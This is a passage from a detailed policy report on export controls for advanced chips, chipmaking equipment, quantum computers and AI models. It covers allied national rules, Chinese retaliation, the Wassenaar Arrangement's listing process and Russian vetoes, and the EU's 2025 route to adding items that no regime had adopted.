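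Japan's new catch-all rules still focus on weapons. A Japanese company that sells an unlisted inspection machine to a Chinese chip factory must now ask how the factory will use it. If the factory makes advanced phone chips and has no link to weapons, the sale needs no licence under the catch-all rules, whereas a US exporter would need one. Japan's End User List also focuses on weapons. It grew by 87 names in October 2025 and for the first time included organisations of concern for conventional weapons, according to *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance software. Exporters are expected to look more closely at sales to listed organisations, but a listing is not a finding of wrongdoing.

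South Korea faced a legal obstacle until August 2024 because its Foreign Trade Act tied the control list to the international regimes. An amendment added items under "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which appears to let the government copy controls adopted by a smaller group of countries. In July 2026, the government proposed to control every chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, according to the law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). Korea's existing entry also had a link-speed condition, like the one the United States dropped in October 2023.

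The Korean draft would still leave gaps. Nvidia's A100 exceeds the US threshold but not the Korean one, and the draft has no density test. It does add a long list of chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines and the deposition machines that lay thin films on the wafer. The government planned for the changes to take effect on 1 September 2026. Korea's catch-all rules are not aimed at China. A revised form for classifying goods would require exporters of catch-all items to choose the destination from Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus.

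Taiwan has gone furthest in naming Chinese companies. Allen and Goldston wrote in March 2025 that no ally had publicly put end-user controls on China's AI and chip companies. That June, Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese businesses now need permits to export to them (CNN (2025)). The two were among 601 additions drawn mainly from the lists of the UN Security Council and friendly countries, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China’s Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Copying names from other governments' lists takes a small agency little work and lets it keep up with Washington.

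Taiwan also requires employees who work on certain core technologies to get official approval before traveling to China, and it screens Taiwanese investment in Chinese chip factories. But Chinese companies can still get help from Taiwanese engineers without bringing them to China. A Taiwanese research institute found in 2024 that engineers in Taiwan had been working remotely for Bitmain, a Chinese company, which used their expertise to design AI chips.

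### EU rules and national licences

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 sets a common list of items that every member state must require a licence to export. National authorities decide the licence applications and investigate and prosecute violations, so a government could require every licence and still grant them all. The common list mostly follows the multilateral regimes, but in 2025 the European Commission added some items that member states had agreed to control without a regime decision.

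Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control other items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it for chipmaking equipment, and France, Germany, Italy and Spain have also adopted controls of their own. A national list binds only exporters in that country. The EU publishes the lists to help members coordinate, but Allen and Goldston found that coordination did not work well because governments consulted one another too little and their laws differed too much.

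The United States therefore has to negotiate with both the European Union and individual member states. An agreement with the EU can change the common control list, but each member state makes its own decisions on export licences. The Dutch government could still grant a licence, and any commitment it made to refuse one would not bind a supplier in Germany.

The EU also has no equivalent of the US Entity List. To stop sales to a named Chinese company, it would have to use sanctions, which require the agreement of all 27 governments. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany would also need sanctions to single out a country, because its export controls apply in principle to every destination. In practice, Germany exempts EU members and other allies from its national list.

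### What the allies sell in China

In the first half of 2024, 49% of ASML's machine revenue came from China. China's share was 41% for the whole of that year and 33% in 2025, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *ASML* (2026). ASML expected a share of about 20% in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The share fell partly because the AI boom increased orders from other countries, and ASML's chief executive said Chinese demand was still strong.

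Japanese companies were similarly dependent on sales to China. China accounted for around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024. Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese maker, earned more than 40% of its revenue in China in the year to March 2024.

These figures probably overstate what the companies would lose from a control in a normal year, because Chinese factories were buying ahead of further restrictions. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the factories spent about $13 billion on DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 and had stockpiled more than 300. A minister who asks ASML or Tokyo Electron to give up Chinese sales will still judge the loss by the latest accounts. The 2024 peak in those sales therefore made the request harder, but by 2026 ASML had less to lose.

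South Korea's memory chip makers have both factories and customers in China. China bought roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, though this includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble products there. According to AMRO (2026), an organisation that monitors East Asian economies, Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes 30% to 40% of the company's flash memory, which stores data when the power is off. In 2020 and 2021, Samsung and SK hynix invested more than $20 billion to buy or build plants in Xi'an and Dalian.

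South Korean chip plants in China need equipment covered by US rules and have depended on temporary US waivers to keep operating. This gives the United States leverage over South Korea that it does not have over the Netherlands. China has leverage too, since it could obstruct operations at the same plants. The South Korean government therefore has reason to avoid offending either country, which helps explain why it has usually acted after Japan and the Netherlands.

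An ally can also gain when another ally restricts its exports. South Korea's trade security agency studied the changes when Japan and the Netherlands extended their export control lists in early 2025. Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reports that the effect on Korean industry would be limited and might even bring opportunities. If Korean firms take the orders that Japanese firms turn down, Japan loses the sales and China still gets much of the equipment.

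Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States must acknowledge and offset these uneven costs if it wants the cooperation to last. Washington has offered access more readily than money. In September 2024 it let exporters send certain quantum and chip technologies without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, but did not include South Korea (Asia Business Daily's *US Quantum Computing and Next-Generation Semiconductor Export Controls*). This exemption rewards governments for alignment but does not replace companies' lost sales in China.

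### How China can retaliate

China's ambassador in The Hague warned that Dutch alignment with the United States "will not be without consequences". On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its new controls on chipmaking equipment, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. The requirement applied to all destinations, but the timing suggested a response to the Dutch controls.

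Rare earths matter to many more companies, because carmakers and arms manufacturers use them in strong magnets. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some car factories in Europe and Japan had to stop production for lack of parts, although European governments and Japan had not imposed the tariffs.

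In January 2026, China singled out Japan by banning exports to it of dual-use goods with military applications. China imposed the ban over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan, not over chip controls, but it could use the same power in a dispute over chips. Such bans can also affect other allies. South Korea's industry ministry expected the ban to affect Korean imports and promised measures against shortages, according to *China's export ban on dual-use items to Japan* (2026).

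The dispute over Nexperia shows how cheap components can give China leverage. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and other products. It is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. In September 2025, the Affiliates Rule put Nexperia at risk of falling under the same US restrictions. The next day, the Dutch government used an emergency law to take the power to block the company's major decisions, because it feared that production and know-how would move to China.

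China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after China began allowing some exports again.

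The dispute continued for at least another year. In July 2026 the two governments agreed to help the companies settle it through talks (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*), but a Chinese court later froze more than €270 million of Nexperia's assets (IO+, 2026, *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings*). In November Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accused of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). An Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech the same month.

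The Dutch government intervened in a company rather than controlling an export, so the case is only a rough guide to how China would respond to a new control on ASML. But it shows that ASML's sales are a poor measure of what the Dutch government has at stake, because retaliation may hurt companies that have nothing to do with lithography, such as carmakers in Germany or Japan.

### The 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands

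The October 2022 rule stopped American companies from selling certain chipmaking machines to China, but Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell theirs. A US official said at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The US government asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict the same kinds of equipment. The three governments reportedly reached a deal in early 2023, but they never published its terms.

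Japan opened a public consultation on 31 March 2023 and put its controls into force on 23 July. They cover 23 types of chipmaking equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but can use simplified bulk licences for 42 countries and regions. China is not among them, so each sale there needs its own licence. The minister in charge said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind".

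The Dutch government announced its plans for export controls in March 2023, published the controls in June and put them into force in September. They covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. Exports of the even more advanced EUV machines already needed a licence.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had to pass a new law. Japan relied on its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, and the Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU regulation. Even so, the Japanese controls came into force more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. The delay was due partly to negotiation and partly to the usual notice given to exporters.

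Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile equipment. The Financial Times found in Chinese customs data that imports of chipmaking equipment rose 72%, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Stockpiling cannot explain all of the rise, because the figures include machines that no government planned to control and Chinese chipmakers were expanding anyway. But buyers had known since March which suppliers would soon need licences, which gave them a strong reason to order early.

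The arrangement also covered much less than the US rule. Wolf, the former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that it would leave three gaps:

- **Services.** Dutch and Japanese engineers can help a Chinese factory make advanced chips without the licence that an American would need.
- **Named buyers.** Dutch and Japanese companies can sell goods that are not on their own countries' lists to Chinese firms on the US Entity List.
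- **Chinese toolmakers.** The United States restricts items for making chipmaking equipment in China. The arrangement had no such control, so Dutch and Japanese suppliers could sell unlisted parts to companies trying to replace ASML and Tokyo Electron.

The gap that lets Chinese toolmakers buy components may do the most damage in the long run, because it helps China make the machines that the allies refuse to sell. It is also hard to close with a list of controlled items. A pump or a mirror mount may be too ordinary to list as sensitive, and the risk depends on who uses it and what they build with it.

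Even where the US and Japanese control lists matched, licensing could differ. The US applied a presumption of denial, which made its licence requirement close to a ban. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption.

Both countries later expanded their lists. The Netherlands added less advanced DUV machines in September 2024 and more measuring and testing equipment in April 2025. Japan added items for newer chip designs and quantum computers in May 2025, and modules and equipment containing programmable chips in February 2026.

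Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts to keep working. Allen and Goldston report an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply parts for machines in China. Chinese companies have stockpiled so many DUV machines that a ban on new sales would take a long time to affect production. Restricting servicing would work faster, but it would also affect older machines that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances.

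### Law, interest and views of the threat

Some of these differences come from law. The Netherlands cannot restrict products made abroad from Dutch designs, and the EU regulation does not allow it to put SMIC on a national blacklist. A minister would need new legislation or EU sanctions to do either, whatever Washington offered in return.

The gap in services has more to do with how governments see the threat. EU, Japanese and Korean rules all allow controls on help with weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS declared that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to such help. The allies have not read their own rules this way because they see advanced chipmaking as an industrial activity that may or may not have a military use. They might be able to adopt the American reading without changing the law, but would have to persuade their courts and companies that supporting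 a phone-chip factory can amount to helping a weapons programme.

Dutch views have moved closer to Washington's. In 2019 the US government reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders to restrict exports of EUV machines by showing them classified intelligence. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continuing to export advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. It also noted the "emphatic appeal" from the United States, the Netherlands' most important security partner, so it is hard to separate the ministry's own judgment from its wish to satisfy an ally.

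Commercial interest is easiest to see when a government has the power to restrict exports but does not use it. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked Germany to stop Carl Zeiss from sending optical components for advanced chip production to China, and that Berlin was reluctant. German law already allowed national controls to protect essential security interests. In July 2024 Germany used its national list to control some inspection and etching equipment, partly to align with the United States, but it did not announce the China-specific controls that US officials wanted.

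## Getting an AI item onto the Wassenaar lists

A new Wassenaar entry reaches many more countries than an agreement with one ally. The EU copies it into its common list, and some countries outside the regime follow it too. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among those with similar controls. Molnár (2026), the head of the regime's secretariat, said in *General Debate Statement* that the regime holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries.

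US law requires the Secretary of State to propose emerging technologies to the multilateral export control regimes. But all 42 Wassenaar members, including Russia, must agree to an entry. Even if nobody objects, a proposal can take well over a year to become law in every member country.

### From a proposal to national law

Members amend the lists in a yearly cycle. The timings below come mainly from *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), which draws on interviews with negotiators and describes the process as of about 2013.

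| Step | Usual timing | Where a proposal can stall |
|---|---|---|
| A government drafts a proposal | Before March | No government will sponsor it |
| It uploads the text to the members' secure network | Early March | |
| The Experts Group holds its first formal session, lasting two weeks | Between March and June | A member objects to the idea itself |
| Experts negotiate informally | Summer | They cannot agree on a threshold |
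| The Experts Group holds its second formal session | September | One member still objects, so the group drops the proposal or holds it over for a year |
| The plenary votes | Early December, over two days | A government withholds its political approval |
| Each member changes its own law | From at once to about a year later | Translation and national procedure cause delays |

Only a government can submit a proposal, though the idea may come from a company or a ministry. Companies often want an item removed because foreign competitors can sell it freely, while defence ministries more often want one added. The form has thirteen parts, including the new wording, a technical justification and a section on whether buyers can get the item elsewhere. A government that wants a new control usually has to describe a military use in concrete terms. A 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, argued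 that they had become light and efficient enough for a soldier to carry as a weapon for dazzling people, and estimated the distance at which they could harm the naked eye.

The members judge proposals for the dual-use list against agreed criteria. The item must be a major or key element of some conventional military capability. Members also consider whether non-members supply it, whether governments can control its export in practice, whether it can be described objectively, and whether another regime already covers it.

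The Experts Group does most of the negotiating. The United States, Britain and Russia typically send ten or more delegates, while some small members rarely send anyone. Working groups take on the harder proposals, and at the end of the first session the group polls every member on each one. Members considered 102 proposals in 2019 and agreed on about 52% of them, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement Updates* by Griffiths (2020), then head of the secretariat. Nearly half therefore failed that year, well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

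Members can reconsider a failed proposal the next year, but an unwritten rule requires its sponsor to withdraw and rewrite it after three years. A proposal can fail regardless of its merit, since several members have at times vetoed every change in a given year to make a wider political point.

How quickly a control takes effect after the plenary depends on national law. The United States put decisions from December 2022 into its regulations on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The EU update that carried over the Wassenaar lists of December 2024 came into force on 15 November 2025 (University of Liège (2025)). A proposal uploaded in March 2024 would thus have taken 20 months to bind a German exporter, even with no opposition. Russia and Ukraine view the dual-use list as a reference list and do not accept it as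 binding, according to a footnote in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011). Russia can therefore block a control that it would not have felt obliged to apply.

### AI software for satellite images

The United States has tried at least once to get an AI item listed. On 6 January 2020, BIS began requiring a licence to export one kind of image-analysis software to every country except Canada. The control covered software that did all of the following:

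- gave the user an interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite or aerial images;
- made the marked samples more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation;
- trained a neural network on the samples;
- used the trained network to find similar objects in other images.

An engineer could check a product against this description, which made it much better than "computer vision", one of the examples in the 2018 consultation. But the control was easy to avoid because it covered only software with all four features. A developer could sell the marking interface separately.

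BIS used its temporary 0Y521 category, which keeps an item under control for a year. BIS can extend the control for two more years if the United States has proposed a matching entry to a multilateral regime. But Wassenaar cancelled all its planned 2020 meetings because of COVID-19 and kept its 2019 lists, according to NTI. BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022, reaching the ordinary three-year limit.

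The proposal appears to have failed. No such software appears among the list changes in NTI's chronology for 2021 to 2024 or in the chair's statement for 2025. Without a permanent entry or a special extension, the software would have returned to EAR99, the class of items that mostly need no licence. The regime does not publish its reasons, but foreign availability was an obvious weakness of the proposal. By the early 2020s, programmers in any country could use free tools and public data to train a network to find vehicles in aerial photographs.

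### Intrusion software

The problems with the 2013 entry on hacking tools began after members adopted it. They wanted to control the spyware that some companies were selling to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run instructions from outside.

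The entry controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself, since doing so might have made anyone who travelled with an infected phone an unwitting exporter. The control on technology also affected researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them. They often have to write working attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and sending a full explanation of the attack to a software maker in another country could require a licence. According to a wiki article on the regime, Google and Facebook objected that the controls would restrict security testing, the sharing of information about threats and the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws.

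The EU added the entry to its list at the end of 2014. BIS proposed its own version in May 2015, met strong opposition from industry and never put that version into force. In March 2016 the US government accepted that members needed to renegotiate the text. At the December 2017 plenary, members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyberattack, and narrowed the software controls to tools for commanding and controlling an intrusion. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. European companies had been subject to the control, which the United States had helped to adopt, for seven of those years.

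The drafters had described what the code does, but attackers and defenders write code that does the same things. An entry on AI models that find software flaws would have the same problem. The companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and an attacker would ask the model to do much the same thing.

### The December 2021 additions

In December 2021 members agreed on several items that matter for advanced chips and engines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, lists four that BIS considered important enough to enact ahead of the rest:

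- gallium oxide and diamond, two semiconductor materials that can withstand higher voltages and temperatures than silicon;
- software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors;
- technology for pressure gain combustion, a way of getting more energy from the fuel in a gas turbine.

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. This reduces leakage and lets manufacturers keep shrinking the transistor, so the software entry is directly relevant to future AI chips.

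BIS said all four items met the criteria of section 1758. It put three of the controls into force on 15 August 2022, eight months after the agreement. The control on design software took effect on 14 October, after companies had a month to comment on how to apply it.

These items had advantages that most AI software lacks. The entries name two materials and one transistor structure, so an exporter can tell fairly easily whether a product is covered. American firms sold most of the leading chip-design software, so few other members had much trade to lose. The transistors were also new. Samsung did not begin mass-producing them until mid-2022, so members had acted before a large civilian market developed. The political timing helped too, since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two months after the agreement.

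### What Russia has blocked since 2022

The regime has no procedure for expelling a member. CSIS notes that expulsion would need a unanimous decision, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. It says Russia wants to keep the international status that membership brings, make sure the regime is not directed against it, and veto proposals that could harm its interests.

Negotiations are confidential, so there is no public list of vetoes, but other members' statements give a reasonably clear picture. The European Commission (2025) wrote that the regimes made only a limited number of changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour following its war of aggression. In May 2024 EU ministers discussed controls that members had agreed "but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).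 So in some cases the technical work seems to have been finished and only Russia's consent was missing.

The blocked proposals probably include some of the most important for computing. Bromley and Maletta (2026), of SIPRI, write that Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. They add that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing at its meetings, and that governments later adopted these controls in national and EU law. NTI also records that members reached no consensus on quantum computing. But some of these proposals might have failed anyway, since many did in 2019.

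Russia has not blocked every change to the lists. In December 2022, at the first plenary since 2019, members agreed on new controls related to supersonic flight and submarine propulsion, both of which have clear military uses. The following year they clarified entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption. In the statement on the December 2025 plenary, the chair reported revised entries on seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. Every list change the chair names either revises an existing entry or removes one. The statement does not mention AI, advanced chips or quantum computers.

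The next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026. In late November, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still gave the December 2025 lists as current. New members face the same obstacle as new list entries, and The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports one case.

US policy has also made it harder to add an AI item. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. A proposal needs a sponsor who can defend its wording through two formal sessions and a summer of informal talks. Without US experts there to do this, an American proposal could fail even if Russia didn't object.

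### What an AI entry would need

Like the fibre laser proposal, a US proposal for an AI item would have to explain how the item improves a particular weapon, such as a drone that recognises vehicles without an operator. It could not rest on Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because the regime deals with conventional arms and targets no country. The entry would apply to every destination, though each government could still refuse licences only for exports to China.

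A Wassenaar entry has to define the item that an exporter sends abroad. For an AI model, this could be the weights, the program that runs them or the training data. An entry on weights would not cover customers' use of a model over the internet unless members agreed that such access counts as a transfer.

The Wassenaar drafting guidelines call for measurable technical parameters that industry already knows, with clear thresholds. They also advise against treating the same item differently according to its use.

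Computer controls show how hard this can be. In the 1980s CoCom repeatedly changed its definition of a controlled computer as new designs got round it. It settled on a measure called composite theoretical performance, which no company used for anything else, so manufacturers had to make extra measurements to find out whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure. In the 1990s a new threshold took about two years to get from proposal to national law, and computers were likely to double in speed in that time, so negotiators had to guess where the market would be by then. Later, users could link many ordinary computers into a powerful one, which made a limit on each machine much less useful. Members kept a reduced control on large single purchases and paid more attention to the software for linking machines.

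Training computation is a better measure in one respect, because developers can work it out from their own records, but it would age in much the same way. Suppose better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year. If a government proposed a threshold in March 2027 and the EU enacted it in November 2028, a developer could by then reach the same ability with less than a third of the original computation. Members could limit this problem with a validity note, which makes a single entry expire on a set date unless they renew it. They have used such notes before, including for one type of semiconductor laser. But renewal would also need consensus, so Russia could end the control by refusing to renew it.

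An AI entry that kept the lists' usual exemptions for public material would not cover open-weight models. Removing those exemptions would restrict publication, which many members would find hard to justify and even harder to enforce. After the trouble over the intrusion software controls, the drafters would also need to protect people who test models for dangerous abilities and share the results with developers in other countries.

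### Specific uses or a training threshold

Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, proposes adding entries at Wassenaar or in the EU for particular sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters for the related software and technology. This would make models easier to classify, because officials could test a model or its training data against a listed recognition system.

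The approach has precedent. Members have already listed several surveillance products, and the 2019 changes that Griffiths describes included new entries for digital investigative tools and for software that monitors communications. Facial recognition would still be a difficult first choice. Companies in China, which is not a member, are among the main suppliers, so the item does badly on foreign availability. Its link to conventional arms is also weaker than its link to repression. And under the drafting guidelines, the entry should not distinguish between a camera that opens an office door and one that picks out protesters. It would need a technical threshold, perhaps the number of faces a system can match at once in a moving crowd.

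Software that finds military targets would fit the regime's purpose better. The Munitions List requires only that an item be specially designed or modified for military use, and in 2019 members used it to control cyber warfare software. But the lists already largely cover models built for weapons, and a description as narrow as the one for satellite image software would miss many civilian models that armies buy and then adapt.

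A training threshold would cover far more, including the general-purpose models that most worried US officials in 2026. It would not distinguish a model used to fill in spreadsheets from one used to plan cyberattacks, and often the same model can do both. This makes it hard to show that the control would not disrupt civil trade. Foreign availability is an even bigger problem, since Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download. BIS dealt with this in its January 2025 control by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. At Wassenaar, the threshold would have to change whenever a company such as Moonshot released a better model, but members change their lists only once a year.

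Entries for specific uses have a better chance of adoption than a training threshold, although they would leave most general-purpose models uncontrolled. A training threshold is better suited to national rules, which a government can revise within weeks. Russia could veto either at Wassenaar, and it has good reason to oppose controls on technology that its forces want. The negotiations might still be useful, because governments could put a well-drafted AI entry into their own laws, as they did with the quantum computing controls they had discussed in Vienna.

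## Agreements among smaller groups of states

Russia's vetoes at Wassenaar do not stop other members from controlling the same items at home. A group of them can agree on how to describe an item and start controlling it at about the same time, without Wassenaar's approval. CSIS lists eleven governments that changed their control lists between February and October 2024, beginning with France and ending with Norway. Britain said it wanted to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system". Norway reasoned that a control's effectiveness depends on as many countries as possible introducing it, because buyers will otherwise get around it.

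### The US rule of September 2024

The United States joined this group on 6 September 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put an interim final rule into force. The rule covers quantum computers and their parts, metal 3D printers, some chipmaking equipment, and the technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors. AI chips stayed under separate rules issued in October 2022 and later.

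Exporters need a licence to send the new items anywhere in the world, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*. EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* reports that BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval for Country Group A:1, which consists of most Wassenaar members, and a presumption of denial for a group that includes China and Russia. BIS decides applications for other destinations case by case.

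A new BIS licence exception, License Exception IEC ("Implemented Export Controls"), allows exports to some allies without a licence application. According to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing*, it covers exports to countries that have enacted equivalent controls, re-exports between those countries, and transfers within them.

Finland qualified for the exception by adopting a new national control list, which took effect on 15 September 2024. The United States made it eligible two days later, according to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*, by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. For example, chipmakers use scanning electron microscopes to inspect circuits. If both countries' lists covered such a microscope, an American company would have needed a licence to sell it to a Finnish buyer on 14 September,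 but could use the exception from 17 September. If the buyer later sold the microscope to Japan, the exception could cover that sale too, because Japan had also begun to control such microscopes. A sale to Malaysia would need both a Finnish licence and a US one.

By CSIS's count, the exception initially covered 24 technologies and eleven countries (Japan, Australia and nine European countries), but not every country qualified for every technology.

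South Korea and Taiwan were missing, although Samsung and TSMC were among the few companies able to make gate-all-around chips. BIS dealt with this through a general licence that lets companies keep sending the technology to users in two groups of friendly countries, which include South Korea and Taiwan, if the work there began by the date of the rule. Companies must report to BIS each year. BIS made a similar concession for deemed exports, letting foreign employees who already had access to the newly controlled technology keep that access without a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

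The exception gives allied ministers a benefit they can cite when they introduce a new control. Finland's government said its list would help the country get high technology from abroad. But the benefit depends on listing an item, regardless of how the government then decides licence applications. BIS alone also decides which countries' controls count as equivalent, so the arrangement is closer to a standing US offer than to an agreement among equals.

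### A quantum computer under four laws

The US entry for quantum computers, 4A906, covers machines with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Machines with 34 qubits need a licence only if their error rate is very low. Larger ones need a licence even at higher error rates, and those with 2,000 qubits or more need one whatever their error rate. Britain had used the same figures earlier in 2024.

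A second item in the rule is cryogenic chips, which are designed to work at temperatures close to absolute zero. Quantum computers often depend on these chips, which sit inside the refrigerator and control the qubits. The table covers both items.

| | Quantum computer | Cryogenic chip | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, first version | PL9014.a.1 | PL9013.a.1 | April 2024 |
| United States | 4A906 | 3A901 | 6 September 2024 |
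| Japan | Own numbering | Own numbering | 8 September 2024 |
| EU | 4A506 | 3A501.a.15 | 15 November 2025 |
| UK, current version | 4A506 | 3A501.a.15 | 16 December 2025 |

The US requirement for quantum items going to most Wassenaar members began 60 days later than the table shows, which gave exporters time to apply.

The UK changed the numbering of its control list because the EU's list applies directly in Northern Ireland, so a company with sites in Belfast and Glasgow had to look up the same quantum computer under two codes. In *NTE 2025/30* (2025), the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority, explained that it was deleting its three national entries and moving their contents into new ones that match the EU's. It moved 17 items this way and added six more.

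Code numbers are less useful for matching US and European controls, so exporters still have to read each description. The US and European codes for a quantum computer differ by one digit, but the United States lists AI chips under 3A090, while the EU put them under 3A501. Finland used 3A901, which is the US code for cryogenic chips.

Britain, the United States and Japan introduced their controls within about five months of one another. The common EU control came 14 months after Japan's, and until then the requirement depended on which member state the exporter was in.

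### How the EU found a legal route

In January 2024 the European Commission published a White Paper on export controls, seeking a way to adopt common controls that Russia was blocking. Several member states had already introduced their own controls. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* reports that France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden had national lists of emerging technologies, which differed in wording, legal form and coverage. The Commission's vice-president, Valdis Dombrovskis, warned that an item controlled in one member state could move freely to another that might not control it, and leave the EU from there.

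Companies also disliked the patchwork but disagreed on how to fix it. According to CSIS, the German engineering association VDMA wanted Wassenaar members to enact the controls they had already discussed, whatever Russia did. Two Swedish industry groups wanted the EU to set up its own export control regime. Digital Europe, which represents technology companies, asked for expert groups on individual technologies and for coordination with the United States.

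The Commission could not freely add items to the common list. The Dual-Use Regulation lets it amend the list to match commitments that the member states have accepted as members of the regimes. The EU itself belongs to only one of the four main regimes, the Australia Group, according to a Commission report published by the Council of the EU. At Wassenaar, the member states represent themselves.

In May 2024 EU ministers considered new legislation that would let the EU add items to its export control list temporarily. The Commission instead interpreted its existing power more broadly. Under that interpretation, a government can accept a commitment even when the Wassenaar Arrangement has adopted nothing. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they "have all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". That statement is the only legal argument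 published in the recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

The argument is open to challenge because the Commission's power rests on membership of the regimes, and a promise that EU governments make to one another is not obviously a Wassenaar commitment. Cyprus made the promise without being a Wassenaar member, which may be why the recital says "also". A company that needed a licence under one of the new entries could raise this in court, but it would have trouble showing that anyone had been overruled. All 27 governments had accepted the controls, and neither the Council nor the Parliament used its power to object to the regulation.

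If the Commission needs every member state to accept a commitment before it can act, one reluctant government can keep an item off the common list, much as Russia can in the Wassenaar Arrangement. This would make it hard to pass an EU control aimed openly at China.

Regulation 2025/2003 took effect on 15 November 2025, almost 22 months after the White Paper but less than six months after the member states' letter. It listed the items that no regime had adopted in entries whose last three digits begin with 5, which exporters call the 500 series. These items include quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, equipment for etching chips and some metal printers. Hogan Lovells describes this as the first time the EU's common list had gone beyond what the regimes agreed. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Revises Dual-Use List* (2025) adds that the regulation brought the EU closer to the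 United States, which had already enacted many of the same controls.

Some member states kept their own control lists. In July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of the national lists still notified to it, with entries from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list covered chipmaking equipment, and the Finnish list covered AI chips and the computers that contain them. Once a list is published, any other member state may require a licence for an item on it under Article 10 of the regulation. Portuguese officials, for example, could stop a shipment of chips that only Finland had listed, without first writing a list of their own.

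### Whether the EU now controls AI chips

The EU's common list has covered some AI chips since November 2025. *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, identifies the entry as 3A501.a.16 and says it differs from Finland's own entry, 3A901.c. Exporters had to check the EU entry first and then the Finnish one. Finland kept its entry, which suggests that it covered some chips the EU entry did not.

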